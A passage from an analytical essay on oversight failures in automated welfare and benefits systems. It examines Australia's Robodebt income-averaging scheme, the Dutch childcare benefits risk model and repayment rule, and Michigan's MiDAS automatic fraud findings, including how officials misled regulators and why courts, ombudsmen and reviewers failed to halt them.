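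People with power over single debts and people with power over the whole scheme all failed to stop Robodebt, at the same time and over the same fault. This supports the sceptic's argument only if both groups failed for the same reasons.

### Dividing a year's income by 26

Robodebt used no learning model, and its central rule was simple arithmetic. Carney treats it as automated decision-making, a category Carney defines separately from AI. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the steps. The Department of Human Services, which delivered benefit payments, took a person's yearly earnings from tax records and spread them evenly over 26 fortnights. It compared this average with what the person had reported earning in each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to show that their report was correct. If the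 person did not show this, the department demanded repayment of the supposed overpayment.

Income averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but it can produce a false debt for someone whose earnings vary. Suppose a person earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the next 13 on benefits, earning nothing. Averaging spreads the year's A$13,000 over all 26 fortnights, at A$500 each. The person truthfully reported no earnings while on benefits, but now appears to have hidden A$6,500. If, for simplicity, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the system calculates an overpayment of A$200 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, or A$2,600 in all.

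| Earnings over the year | Reported while on benefits | True overpayment | Overpayment by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| A$500 every fortnight | A$500 a fortnight | A$0 | A$0 |
| A$1,000 a fortnight off benefits, nothing on them | Nothing | A$0 | A$2,600 |
| Nothing off benefits, A$1,000 a fortnight on them | Nothing | A$5,850 | A$2,600 |

All three people earn A$13,000 in the year, so the yearly figure can't distinguish the honest person in the second row from the dishonest one in the third. Averaging produces a false debt for the honest person and less than half of the real debt for the dishonest one.

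People on benefits often have irregular earnings. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the Royal Commission, writes in Austaxpolicy that averaging works especially badly for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. A student who claims benefits until December and starts a full-time job in January does both in the same tax year.

Anyone who worked through an example like the one above would have seen the fault, even without technical skill, and deleting the rule would have fixed it without retraining. The sceptic's worry that people lack the expertise to judge a complex system therefore hardly applies to Robodebt, and the scheme's long survival is harder to excuse.

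Staff also averaged incomes before the scheme, but fairly seldom, and usually with the person's agreement and other evidence that the average was representative, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). In April 2015 a policy official supported the new process on the understanding that averaging would remain a last resort, and in 2016 and 2017 the department constantly repeated that phrase to defend itself. Yet between mid-2017 and mid-2020, staff and software used averaging in roughly 52% to 66% of debt calculations, depending on the year.

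### The people who saw single debts

Human Services started the scheme on 1 July 2015 with staff doing the calculations, and they used averaging on a far larger scale than before. The online system that went live in July 2016 took compliance officers out of the calculation. Early in 2017, after an outcry, the minister responsible restored a manual step before any debt was calculated by averaging. The Royal Commission considered the removal of people a key factor in the harm. But reviewers whose job was to apply a faulty rule offered little protection against it. Staff had been applying the same rule before the online system arrived, and the manual step did not end the unlawful debts.

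The scheme also moved most of the work of checking to the people it accused. It covered income as far back as the 2010–11 tax year, so people might have to document their fortnightly pay from five or six years earlier. When Human Services ran trials with 2,600 people in May and June 2015, about 60% did not reply to its attempts to contact them, far above the rate assumed in the budget forecasts. The scheme used averaging when people failed to disprove its figures, so not replying could result in a debt. A draft briefing on the trials never reached the head of the department, at least in writing.

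Some of the remaining staff noticed problems. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, became concerned that the process could not gather the information needed to calculate a debt properly. In early 2016 Taylor told a supervisor, an internal help desk and then more senior managers, and in January 2017 wrote to the head of the department. Taylor understood the problem but had no power to correct it. This failure differs from those in the experiments on case review, such as when Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands without noticing them.

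Tribunal members had that power for the few debts that reached them, about one in 2,000. One member was Carney, who has also written about Robodebt. On 8 March 2017 Carney ruled that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment, and told Human Services to recalculate the debt from fortnightly salary records, which it had the legal power to obtain. Carney found the fault from a single file and did not need to compare thousands of cases, because the objection applied to every debt based on averaging alone.

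A lawyer at Human Services reviewed the ruling and found no error of law and no grounds for appeal. The department complied in that one case and kept averaging everyone else's income. An appeal to the tribunal's second level would have made the ruling public, as The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* points out. In 2018 the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, dropped an appeal it had under way after a lawyer noted that the case would expose the legal problem and undermine the "whole approach".

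The secrecy also affected later cases. According to the Attorney-General's Department, Human Services justified ignoring the rulings partly by saying that tribunal members disagreed with one another. But Human Services did not tell members about the earlier rulings or its decisions not to appeal them, so a member hearing a later case had less reason to doubt averaging than Human Services' own lawyers did.

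The warning reached the department's chief lawyer. In April 2017, the manager of the appeals branch compiled and sent a summary of tribunal cases, followed in May by an updated version that included the March ruling. Nobody used the summaries to ask whether the scheme was legal.

Even deaths did not lead to a review of the whole scheme. By July 2017 the minister knew of at least two people who had died by suicide and whose families thought the scheme had been a factor. The department investigated one of the deaths at the minister's request, but mainly checked whether staff had followed procedure in that case. The Royal Commission later heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide, and was confident there had been other such deaths.

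### From the 2014 advice to the end of averaging

Compliance staff at Human Services proposed the scheme in June 2014. Later that year a lawyer at Social Services advised that a debt based on averaging yearly income "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". Also in 2014, Human Services compared debts calculated by averaging with debts calculated manually and found that just over 95% of them differed. The figure doesn't include the size or direction of the differences, but it is the kind of aggregate evidence that case reviewers lack, and Human Services had it before sending any letters.

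In January 2015 officials at Social Services again objected that the plan would need new legislation. Human Services responded by taking the words "smoothing" and "averaging" out of a draft briefing for the Minister for Social Services, Scott Morrison. The version Morrison signed on 20 February still mentioned that the law might have to change. But the proposal that went to Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee on 25 March made no reference to "any legal impediments", according to a Royal Commission finding quoted in LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales. The proposal promised "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated", and the committee approved it.

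The government made this system-level decision before adopting Robodebt, which is when Green wants institutional oversight to concentrate. Elected ministers reviewed the agency's written case for the system, but the review failed because the agency had left out the most important feature. Cabinet papers are secret, and the ministers had only the proposal. The review Green proposes would be public, so outsiders such as welfare lawyers might have noticed the omission.

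By January 2017 the press, welfare groups and some politicians were attacking the scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission writes that Human Services paused the online system that month to fix problems people had encountered, and that the system resumed after the Ombudsman reported in April. The Royal Commission describes a narrower pause in which, from February until August, the department stopped applying averaged tax data to people who had received a first letter but had not started or finished a review. If that is right, the pause was a partial halt covering one group of cases. The scheme continued under a new name.

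The department therefore halted part of the system, looked for faults, modified it and restarted it. These steps covered nearly everything that system-level authority can involve, but the department kept using income averaging. The minister, Alan Tudge, ordered changes to the process and added the manual step, but was not open to altering the scheme's basic features because he believed Cabinet's decision to adopt them was binding. The Royal Commission accepted this, but said a minister could still have investigated the problems and taken them to more senior colleagues.

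On 6 January the acting head of Human Services asked for legal advice on averaging, which the department had never obtained for the scheme. Staff began work on an answer but abandoned it within weeks. By then, internal lawyers had come up with only weak arguments for averaging.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent investigator of complaints against government agencies, opened an inquiry the same month. Officials from Social Services met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January and did not mention the 2014 advice. Their department then obtained new advice that averaging was lawful as a last resort. When the Ombudsman asked for legal advice in February, the department sent only the new advice. On 1 March, after a further request, it sent both advices combined in one document and falsely said that Human Services had changed its plan in response to the first. It left out the instructions given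 to the lawyer who wrote the 2014 advice, which would have shown that the advice concerned essentially the same plan.

Accounts differ on what the Ombudsman concluded in April. The anti-corruption commission says the Ombudsman found the system consistent with legislation and policy, while the Royal Commission faults the Ombudsman's report for not examining the scheme's legality. The report relied heavily on a letter, printed as an appendix, in which the head of Social Services gave an assurance that the scheme complied with the law. The letter's writer had not seen the 2014 advice or asked whether any existed. For the next two years, officials and ministers cited the report as an endorsement.

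Deception only partly explains this. By March 2017 the Ombudsman had seen the 2014 advice, though not the instructions for it, and the briefing Morrison had signed, which referred to a change in the law. The Ombudsman could compel officials to answer questions and hand over documents, and could have paid for independent legal advice. The Royal Commission found that successive holders of the office were hesitant to use their powers even when the circumstances clearly called for it.

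Averaging resumed in full in August 2017. The consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) had spent February to June examining the scheme for Human Services and had nearly finished a critical report, which the department never received. In July a leading barrister, Peter Hanks, publicly presented a paper arguing that the scheme didn't comply with social security law. Human Services lawyers emailed summaries to colleagues during the talk, but the department took no action.

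In 2018 Social Services asked the law firm Clayton Utz about averaging. The firm sent draft advice in August, which the department paid for but never had finalised. More than a year later the scheme was still raising unlawful debts. Early in 2019 the Ombudsman drafted a follow-up report with a section on legality. The head of Human Services objected, writing that the scheme's legal position was "not uncertain", and the Ombudsman removed the section.

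By then two women had gone to the Federal Court. Madeleine Masterton filed a claim in February 2019 and Deanna Amato filed another in June. On 27 March government lawyers advised in draft that Masterton had good prospects of winning, and recommended getting senior counsel's opinion on the scheme as a whole. The department took five months to prepare and deliver a request to the Solicitor-General, the government's top legal adviser. After that, events moved faster:

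- **24 September 2019:** the Solicitor-General's opinion, that the use of averaging did not comply with the law, reached the agency running the scheme.
- **11 October:** counsel advised that the government had no "properly arguable defence" to Amato's claim.
- **29 October:** the minister, now Stuart Robert, learned of the opinion.
- **7 November:** Social Services received it.
- **19 November:** the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely on the basis of averaging, and lawyers filed a class action on the same day.
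- **27 November:** the Federal Court made its orders in Amato's case, which Carney cites for the point that such debt decisions were legally "irrational".
- **30 June 2020:** the government closed the scheme altogether.

Even after its most senior lawyer gave an opinion, the government took eight weeks to announce a halt. The responsible minister was not told of the opinion for the first five weeks.

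### Who misled whom

The Royal Commission referred six people to the anti-corruption commission, which reported in March 2026 after 35 days of private hearings. It found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

| Person and role at the time | Royal Commission, 2023 | Anti-corruption commission, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, senior manager, Human Services | Deliberately acted to mislead Cabinet in 2015 | Corrupt conduct: intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 |
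| Serena Wilson, deputy secretary, Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman in 2017 | Corrupt conduct: intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017 |
| Catherine Halbert, group manager, Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman in 2017 | No corrupt conduct |
| Annette Musolino, chief counsel, Human Services | Held back legal advice in 2017 and overstated the case for averaging in 2018 | No corrupt conduct |
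| Kathryn Campbell, head of Human Services | Knew the Cabinet proposal was misleading; in 2017 stopped the request for legal advice and the delivery of PwC's report | No corrupt conduct |
| Scott Morrison, Minister for Social Services | Allowed Cabinet to be misled by not making an obvious inquiry | No corrupt conduct |

The National Anti-Corruption Commission examined whether each person's conduct met the definition of corruption in its own Act, but did not re-examine the scheme as a whole. To find corruption, it had to be reasonably satisfied on the balance of probabilities. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions from its hearings could not be used in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak.

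The anti-corruption commission's 2026 report cleared four people and also differs from the Royal Commission on whom Withnell misled. The Royal Commission wrote of an attempt to mislead Cabinet, while the anti-corruption commission found that Withnell misled officials at Social Services who were helping to prepare the submission. On that finding, the information was lost a step earlier, at the department whose lawyers had already objected and might have objected again.

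The Royal Commission inferred that Campbell had decided not to take delivery of PwC's report, but the evidence for this also looks weaker than it did. When the anti-corruption commission demanded any record of such an instruction or decision, PwC produced eight documents, none of which contained one.

If only two of the six acted corruptly, dishonesty explains less of what happened and ordinary institutional behaviour must explain more. The Royal Commission described how people at both departments expected their superiors not to want bad news, left advice in draft, and assumed somebody else had checked the law.

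The anti-corruption commission at first decided, in April 2024, not to investigate any of the six. Its inspector then found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest over one of them, and an outside judge reconsidered the decision. The investigation began a year after the refusal.

### How many people, and how much money

Published figures for Robodebt vary because they count different things.

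| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 866,857 | Reviews that officials planned in early 2015 |
| 794,000 | Unfounded debts that the scheme raised |
| 526,000 | People who received those debts |
| 125,000 | Registered claimants in the 2026 settlement |

Carney's counts of debts and people work out to about 1.5 debts per person. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a figure of "more than 500,000 victims", which is consistent with Carney's count of 526,000 people.

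Estimates of the cost vary because they measure different things. The government had to repay or write off A$1.751 billion in debts. It agreed to pay another A$112 million in a first class action settlement, and A$548.5 million in a second after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence. These add up to the A$2.4 billion that news reports usually give. The Royal Commission's figure of A$565 million is the A$971 million spent on running and winding up the scheme minus the A$406 million it is thought to have saved. The budget had forecast savings of A$4.77 billion.

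Justice Jonathan Beach of the Federal Court approved the second settlement on 23 June 2026, as SBS News (2026) reports in *Robodebt victims share in millions*. The claimants will share A$475 million, an average of A$3,800 each. *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026) reports that the company that financed the class action has appealed over its own share.

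### Causes at both levels

The drive for savings damaged both the review of individual cases and the oversight of the whole scheme. It was a reason to review hundreds of thousands of people without hiring enough staff to do it properly, and to make recipients find the evidence. It was also a reason for senior officials not to ask whether the scheme was lawful, since the promised savings depended on averaging. The Royal Commission concluded that with so much attention on savings it was "never an option to stop". This shared cause supports the structural critics whom Carney discusses. But it has little to do with why reviewers fail in experiments, and the causes found there, tiredness and excessive trust in a machine, did not keep Robodebt going.

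A second common cause, closer to the sceptic's argument, is that Human Services largely controlled what everybody else knew. Tribunal members did not hear about one another's rulings, Cabinet did not hear about averaging, and the Ombudsman relied on assurances from the departments under investigation. The people overseeing the whole scheme were in much the same position as a reviewer who has only the system's own reason for a refusal.

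The department's public statistics had the same weakness. It announced that about 80% of the first letters sent in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt. Critics called the remaining 20% an error rate, which the department denied. Neither figure could show how many debts were correct, because the department could calculate a debt by averaging and then count it as a success. The manual recalculations of 2014 were a much better test, and their results had been poor.

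Some officials also missed the fault because Human Services had averaged incomes for years, and its staff believed that this made the practice legitimate. The officials who wrote the proposal said that averaging had "always been used", and the Royal Commission found the belief so entrenched that the department's lawyers could not give it the scrutiny their profession required. An acting head who asked about the law in January 2017 was repeatedly told that averaging was a long-standing practice. Asking more people inside the department would have produced the same answer. But people who could see the fault were never hard to find, since neither outsiders nor the Social Services lawyer in 2014 shared the belief.

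Other failures affected only the review of individual debts. Missing payslips, unanswered letters and the removal of compliance officers did not obstruct an institution with the authority to halt the scheme. The heads of the two departments could have had a few hundred debts recalculated from real pay records at any time.

The division of work between Human Services and Social Services made it harder to review the legality of the scheme as a whole. The departments were often reluctant to share legal advice, and each could treat legality as the other's responsibility. When the Office of Legal Services Coordination, which oversees the government's legal work, raised the matter in January 2017, it accepted Human Services' assurance and never asked Social Services. Reviewers of single cases seldom have this problem, because it is clear who is responsible for each decision.

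Halting Robodebt would have left nobody without an income, whereas halting the model in the imaginary benefits agency leaves thousands of claimants without a decision. Parliament had also just abolished the six-year limit on recovering such debts, so real overpayments would not have expired during an investigation. The loss would have fallen almost entirely on the budget. If institutions should halt a system whenever there is serious doubt about it and stopping it does little harm, the people in charge should have halted Robodebt by January 2017 at the latest, and the Royal Commission thought so too. The case shows that authority, evidence and an easy choice are not enough when the people in charge do not want to halt the system.

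### Why a court succeeded

The Federal Court's finding that the scheme was unlawful rested on a legal point that earlier overseers had already identified. A government lawyer made it in 2014, and Carney's ruling in March 2017 contained it, 32 months before the government gave up averaging. The Prime Minister of Australia credits the court's finding with ending the scheme, but the court did not order the halt. The government had announced the change eight days before the court made its orders, prompted by the prospect of losing in public.

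Human Services tried in court what had worked at the tribunal. Five days after Masterton filed her claim, the department recalculated her debt. According to the Attorney-General's Department's summary, the Royal Commission saw this as part of a strategy to avoid any ruling on averaging. The government tried to avoid a ruling in Amato's case too. The department could lose at the tribunal without publicity and carry on, but a court would hear the case in public, and its view of the law would have been far harder to confine to one claimant. Disposing of Masterton's claim would also not have been enough, because Amato had brought one too.

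Litigation also forced the government to consult people who did not depend on the scheme. It needed lawyers to defend averaging in court, and they told it that the argument was poor. Officials had been able to set aside Clayton Utz's advice because no deadline required them to use it. A court timetable made it much harder to put off dealing with legal advice, but not impossible, since the government still spent five months on the request to the Solicitor-General.

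Robodebt was also easier to stop through a single case because it applied one rule, averaging, to hundreds of thousands of people. A judge could decide from one person's debt that averaging was an unlawful way to prove any of the debts. A learned model that wrongly refuses some recent movers and treats the rest correctly would be much harder to stop this way, because one claimant's file would prove only one mistake. Averaging was also unlawful, unlike the rule in Carney's thought experiment.

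Robodebt most strongly supports the view that each level of oversight depends on the other. Individual cases brought about the halt, but only once they went to a body that the department could neither mislead for long nor ignore. The 2014 comparison of debts had achieved nothing, even though it was better evidence of widespread error than any one case.

Relying on lawsuits is risky because somebody with a debt has to be willing to sue, and usually needs free legal help. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme asked the government to take account of legal aid's public interest work when deciding its funding. It also recommended that agencies stop collecting a debt while the person disputes it, which would be an automatic halt, but only for that case. For whole systems, it suggested that the government consider giving a body the power to "monitor and audit" automated decisions. The recommendation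 does not mention a power to stop them, so an auditor who found another rule like averaging might still have to persuade a minister or wait for somebody to sue.

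## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Michigan's fraud system

Between 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud and often demanded tens of thousands of euros from them. Parents went to court over the rule that put them in debt, and for years the country's highest administrative court sided with the government. The best-known part of the scandal is a model that scored applications for risk, but officials decided every application it selected. Michigan, by contrast, used a computer system to accuse tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud, and nobody checked its findings.

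### How the Dutch model chose applications

Childcare benefit covers between a third and 96% of a family's childcare costs, with larger shares for poorer families. The benefits service, which was then part of the tax authority, pays the money in advance and calculates the exact entitlement later, so a family that makes a mistake may have to pay some of it back. From April 2013 to November 2019, the service used a risk classification model to choose which new applications and changes its staff should check before each month's payments. It also used the model for housing benefit.

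*Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021), a letter to parliament, explains how the model worked. Staff trained it on thousands of applications that officials had already judged correct or incorrect. It used dozens of indicators, such as income, number of children and the distance from home to the childcare provider. Each application got a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for those that more closely resembled the incorrect examples. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. The service sent its officials as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had time to check.

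The officials knew neither the score nor the reason for the selection. They compared the application with the legal requirements and, if something looked wrong, asked the parent for documents. New applicants sometimes waited months for their first payment, while existing claimants kept getting the old amount as they waited for any increase. If a parent didn't send the documents, or the service failed to record them properly, the parent could wrongly lose benefits.

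Automation bias probably explains little of what went wrong, because officials never saw the scores, although they may have assumed that a selected application had something wrong with it. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggested that giving hotline staff in Allegheny County scores without reasons had encouraged them to look into cases themselves. But hiding the reasons prevented Dutch officials from finding out which characteristics the model used. An official might have noticed that many of the selected parents were foreign, but could not have known that they were selected partly because of their nationality.

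*Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a study by the benefits service of its own past work, reports that 60% to 70% of the selected applications ended with a lower benefit or none. This looks like a good hit rate, but parents could also lose benefit because of missing paperwork. In a sample of 600 childcare applications that the model had selected, the service had written to 448 parents for documents. Of these, 221 did not reply or replied incompletely, and only 71 of them got a reminder. (The sample deliberately mixed different outcomes, so the shares may differ among all selected parents.)

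The service also retrained the model on its officials' decisions. If a parent missed a letter and lost the benefit, their application could therefore become a training example of an incorrect application, which could make the model more likely to select similar parents. Some training examples came from randomly chosen applications, which would have limited this effect.

### Nationality in the model

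One indicator recorded whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. People with both Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch. A "no" raised the risk score by an amount that depended on the other indicators. According to the Ministerie van Financiën, staff included the indicator partly because of a recent fraud in which a gang registered Bulgarians at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. Staff had also found more mistakes in applications from people without Dutch nationality.

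The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found this indicator unlawful and discriminatory in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (July 2020). Nationality matters to entitlement because foreigners must be living in the country lawfully, but the service could have used an indicator for whether applicants met that condition. The government's reply, Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2020), notes that the regulator did not find ethnic profiling, since the service had not set out to distinguish people by ethnicity. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls it racial profiling, arguing that scoring foreigners as riskier treats a whole group as suspect. The government and Amnesty disagree more about the definition of profiling than about what the model did.

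The service removed the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the housing model after April 2019. It did so because retraining had shown that nationality no longer helped predict mistakes, not because anyone had decided the indicator was discriminatory. The deputy ombudsman had questioned the indicator in 2013 and, after hearing the service's explanation, concluded that the rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in practice.

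Removing nationality also left other indicators that could have a similar effect. In April 2022 an analysis found that one of these indicators, based on age and citizen service number, had also been discriminatory. The people selected were often single, on low incomes and without Dutch nationality.

The service could have found this pattern much earlier by looking at whom the model selected. It evaluated the model's technical performance, the handling of cases and the money recovered. But according to the Ministerie van Financiën, it did not properly examine the output as a whole for more than six years, until late 2019, when it described the 1,000 highest-scoring childcare applications to an outside committee. Foreign nationality, a family income below €20,000 and single parenthood were all overrepresented. This was partly because poorer families get larger benefits, but the ministry could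 not rule out bias.

### The repayment rule and the fraud team

Much of the harm came from a repayment rule that applied whether or not the model had selected a family. Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs themselves. If they paid late or too little, or if a signature was missing from the contract, the service could reclaim the entire benefit.

Suppose a family's childcare costs €20,000 a year. The benefit covers 90%, or €18,000, and the parents should pay the other €2,000 but pay only €1,500. If the government covered 90% of the €19,500 the provider received, the benefit would be €17,550 and the family would owe €450. Under the strict rule, the family would owe the full €18,000, forty times as much. The rule harmed poor families most because they had received the largest benefits.

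According to Amnesty International, if officials had marked parents as fraudsters and the parents had to repay more than €3,000, the service automatically added a second label, "deliberate intent or gross negligence", and they lost the right to pay in instalments. The tax authority also had to recover enough money to pay for its new fraud detection methods, which gave it a reason to reclaim as much as possible.

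A third source of harm was a team that investigated childcare agencies for organised fraud. Between 2013 and mid-2016, the benefits service sometimes stopped payments to all the parents who used a suspect agency before looking at their documents. In one case, later nicknamed "Hawaii", the local government had received tips about a childminding agency in Eindhoven. In 2012 a judge found no fraud, and visits to sixteen childminders in late 2013 found none either. In April 2014 officials nevertheless classified 317 of the agency's clients as fraudsters, almost all of whom had dual nationality.

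Officials also searched for people by nationality without using the model. According to Amnesty International, a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality led officials to investigate all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Replacing the model with human judgement would therefore not have kept nationality out of the service's decisions.

| | Risk model | Strict repayment rule | Fraud team |
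|---|---|---|---|
| How it reached a family | The application had a high score | The service found a mistake, by whatever route | The family used a suspect childcare agency |
| Who decided | An official who could not see the score | Officials, following the law as the courts read it | Officials, sometimes for a whole group of parents |
| Role of nationality | An indicator until October 2018 | None in the rule itself | Officials searched by nationality |
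| How it ended | Unused from November 2019, permanently halted in July 2020 | The highest administrative court changed its reading in October 2019 | The government suspended the team's work in 2020 |

The model selected about 26,000 childcare applications, a figure easily confused with the similar number of wrongly accused parents. Across both benefits, it selected more than 80,000 people. The government has recognised about 5,500 of them, or 7%, as victims of the scandal, though the model may not be the reason they became victims.

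To isolate the model's effect, the benefits service compared the 600 childcare files with 600 others it had selected only because the benefit was large. Officials treated the model's group no more harshly than the other. Among parents who had not replied fully to a request for documents, 32% of the model's group got a reminder, compared with 7% of the others. This suggests that the harsh treatment came from the service's general practice, but the model still determined who received it, and the researchers did not examine whether it had selected the right people. Their comparison group for housing benefit was also unsuitable.

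### Warnings inside and outside the tax authority

Some officials recognised the injustice early. One who handled parents' objections between 2014 and 2016 told a supervisor several times that the service was treating them unfairly. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote an internal memo about parents in the Hawaii case that called the service's conduct reprehensible and recommended compensation. Neither warning changed the policy, and the public did not learn about the memo until October 2020. Like Colleen Taylor in Australia, both officials understood the problem but could not correct it.

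In August 2017 the National Ombudsman published a report on 232 of the Hawaii families. The Ombudsman found the service's approach disproportionately harsh and recommended compensation. The case got wide attention only a year later, through reporting by the broadcaster RTL Nieuws and the newspaper *Trouw*.

The data protection authority had the power to demand documents, but the first answer it received was false. In April and July 2017 it heard that the benefits service might be using nationality to decide whom to check. The tax authority replied in July that it held no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. The head of the benefits service corrected this in April 2019. That month the data protection authority's investigators visited the service's offices, questioned staff and obtained the model's scorecards, which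 listed nationality among the indicators.

The regulator's report came out fifteen months later. In December 2021 the regulator fined the finance minister, who was responsible for the tax authority, €2.75 million, according to the technology publication Computable. The tax authority had stopped using the model two years earlier. The regulator established the facts once it used its powers, but the false answer had delayed it by nearly two years. Australia's Ombudsman lost time over Robodebt in much the same way.

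### Judges and members of parliament

Deception does not explain why the courts failed. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, repeatedly confirmed that parents had to repay everything. Some of these parents had used an agency whose director went to prison for forgery and fraud. In October 2019 the court reversed its position and held that the tax authority could consider whether repayment was proportionate in each case.

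For years, appealing to the court could not reveal that the rule was wrong, because the judges agreed with it. In terms of the warning chain, the share of strict repayments that reviewers overturned was close to zero, so more appeals would have made little difference. This is better evidence for the sceptic than anything in Robodebt. The judges were independent and expert, had time to study each case, and could see what the rule did to a family, yet like the agency, they failed to see that the rule was wrong. They eventually corrected their reading of it, and that affected every family under the rule.

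Parliament had noticed part of the problem much earlier. In November 2010 the lower house voted that the government should recover money from fraudulent agencies instead of from parents who had acted in good faith. The minister for social affairs answered that the law did not allow this and that parents could sue the agencies. Parliament could have changed the law, but after the Bulgarian fraud became public in 2013, it pressed for stricter enforcement. That fraud involved some 800 people and about €4 million over six years.

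A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the cabinet resigned the following month. A second inquiry, which reported in February 2024, found that the cabinet and parliament had failed residents, that agencies had acted unlawfully and that the courts had offered no protection, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024). The inquiry also criticised the model for using statistically irrelevant indicators and not correcting for bias.

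In November 2019 the benefits service stopped having officials check the model's selections because it needed them to work through a growing backlog of objections and complaints. In July 2020 the service's management team halted the model permanently because the model did not meet European data protection rules. The service had not adequately described the privacy risks in the assessment that those rules require, and the management team did not approve a finished assessment until March 2021. The ministry's stated reasons for the two decisions did not concern whether the model had been selecting the wrong families.

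Compensating the parents has been much harder than halting the model. By mid-2021, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward, and 19,000 had received at least €30,000. The cabinet had hoped to finish by 2027, but an emergency committee warned in January 2025 that the work would take another 15 to 20 years if the government kept its approach. The committee thought government agencies were not generous enough to set the compensation and recommended that a private foundation do most of the work. Sandra Palmen has been the state secretary in charge of redress since December 2024, apart from two weeks in 2025.

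### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) began handling unemployment claims in 2013. It determined whether people qualified for benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud. Until August 2015, it could find someone guilty of fraud and impose a penalty without any staff reviewing the case. Government Technology reports that Michigan's penalties were the highest in the country, at four times the sum in question, and that the state took the money from people's wages and tax refunds.

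The best figures on MiDAS's mistakes come from the state's unemployment agency, which re-examined 62,784 unappealed fraud findings made between October 2013 and August 2015. The results appear in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| | Computer alone | Computer, then an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
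| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Number reversed (approximate) | 34,200 | 9,900 |
| Number upheld (approximate) | 6,000 | 12,600 |

Press reports often give an error rate of 93%, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported when the state had checked only some of its cases. The Associated Press (2017) explains that this rate applied to more than 20,000 findings made by the computer alone. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) put the rate for findings that involved an investigator at 47.5% in May, three months before the final figure of 44%.

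A reversal did not necessarily mean that the person owed nothing. In most reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. In others, an employer had reported wages for a whole quarter, and the agency later found that the person had not earned them in the weeks they claimed benefits. A quarterly total doesn't show when somebody was working, a fault similar to the one in Robodebt.

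The agency also had evidence that something was wrong with its data. Judges' decisions in individual appeals, along with internal records released under freedom of information law, suggested that there had been problems moving records to MiDAS from a 30-year-old mainframe. Government Technology reports that officials would neither confirm nor deny such problems.

### Did the investigators help?

The difference between 85% and 44% is weak evidence that human review halves the error rate, because the agency did not assign cases to investigators at random, and the ones it referred may have been stronger from the start. The review behind these figures also covered only cases that ended in a fraud penalty, so it left out any accusation that an investigator examined and dropped.

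The investigators' success rate could therefore be almost anything. Suppose that MiDAS referred 100 cases to them and that 85 of the accusations were false, the same share as in the cases it decided alone. If the investigators confirmed all 15 true accusations and 12 of the false ones, 12 of the 27 resulting penalties would be wrong, or 44%. They would have caught 73 of the 85 false accusations, or 86%. But if only 44 of the 100 accusations were false, the investigators could have approved every one of them and 44% of the penalties would still be wrong.

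Either way, people confirmed thousands of false accusations. An agency that required an investigator to approve every fraud finding, and changed nothing else, could still make many mistakes.

The review gives clearer evidence that a low appeal rate doesn't mean the findings were right. People had appealed only 4,955 of the roughly 67,700 findings from those years, or about 7%, yet the agency later reversed about 70% of the findings that nobody had appealed. In the Netherlands, parents and tenants lodged 3,700 objections against almost 93,000 selected applications, or about 4%, and that low rate isn't much evidence that the decisions were right either.

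People in Michigan may have stayed silent partly because they did not understand the accusation. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that the state's Auditor General told the agency to explain better why it was accusing people of fraud.

### How Michigan stopped them

By August 2015, critics were saying publicly that MiDAS was ruining the lives of people it had wrongly accused. Officials replied that it was saving money and rooting out fraud, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* (2015). That same month, 22 months after the earliest cases in the review, the agency partially halted the system. It stopped automatic fraud findings, the function that did the most damage, and required staff to verify accusations, but it kept using MiDAS to process claims.

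The halt did not help people whom MiDAS had already accused. Congressman Sander Levin called for a full review in December 2016, after the first results came out. In February 2017 the agency settled a federal lawsuit over the automatic findings. The settlement made the August 2015 changes binding, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). The agency finished its review in August 2017, two years after the halt, and said it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

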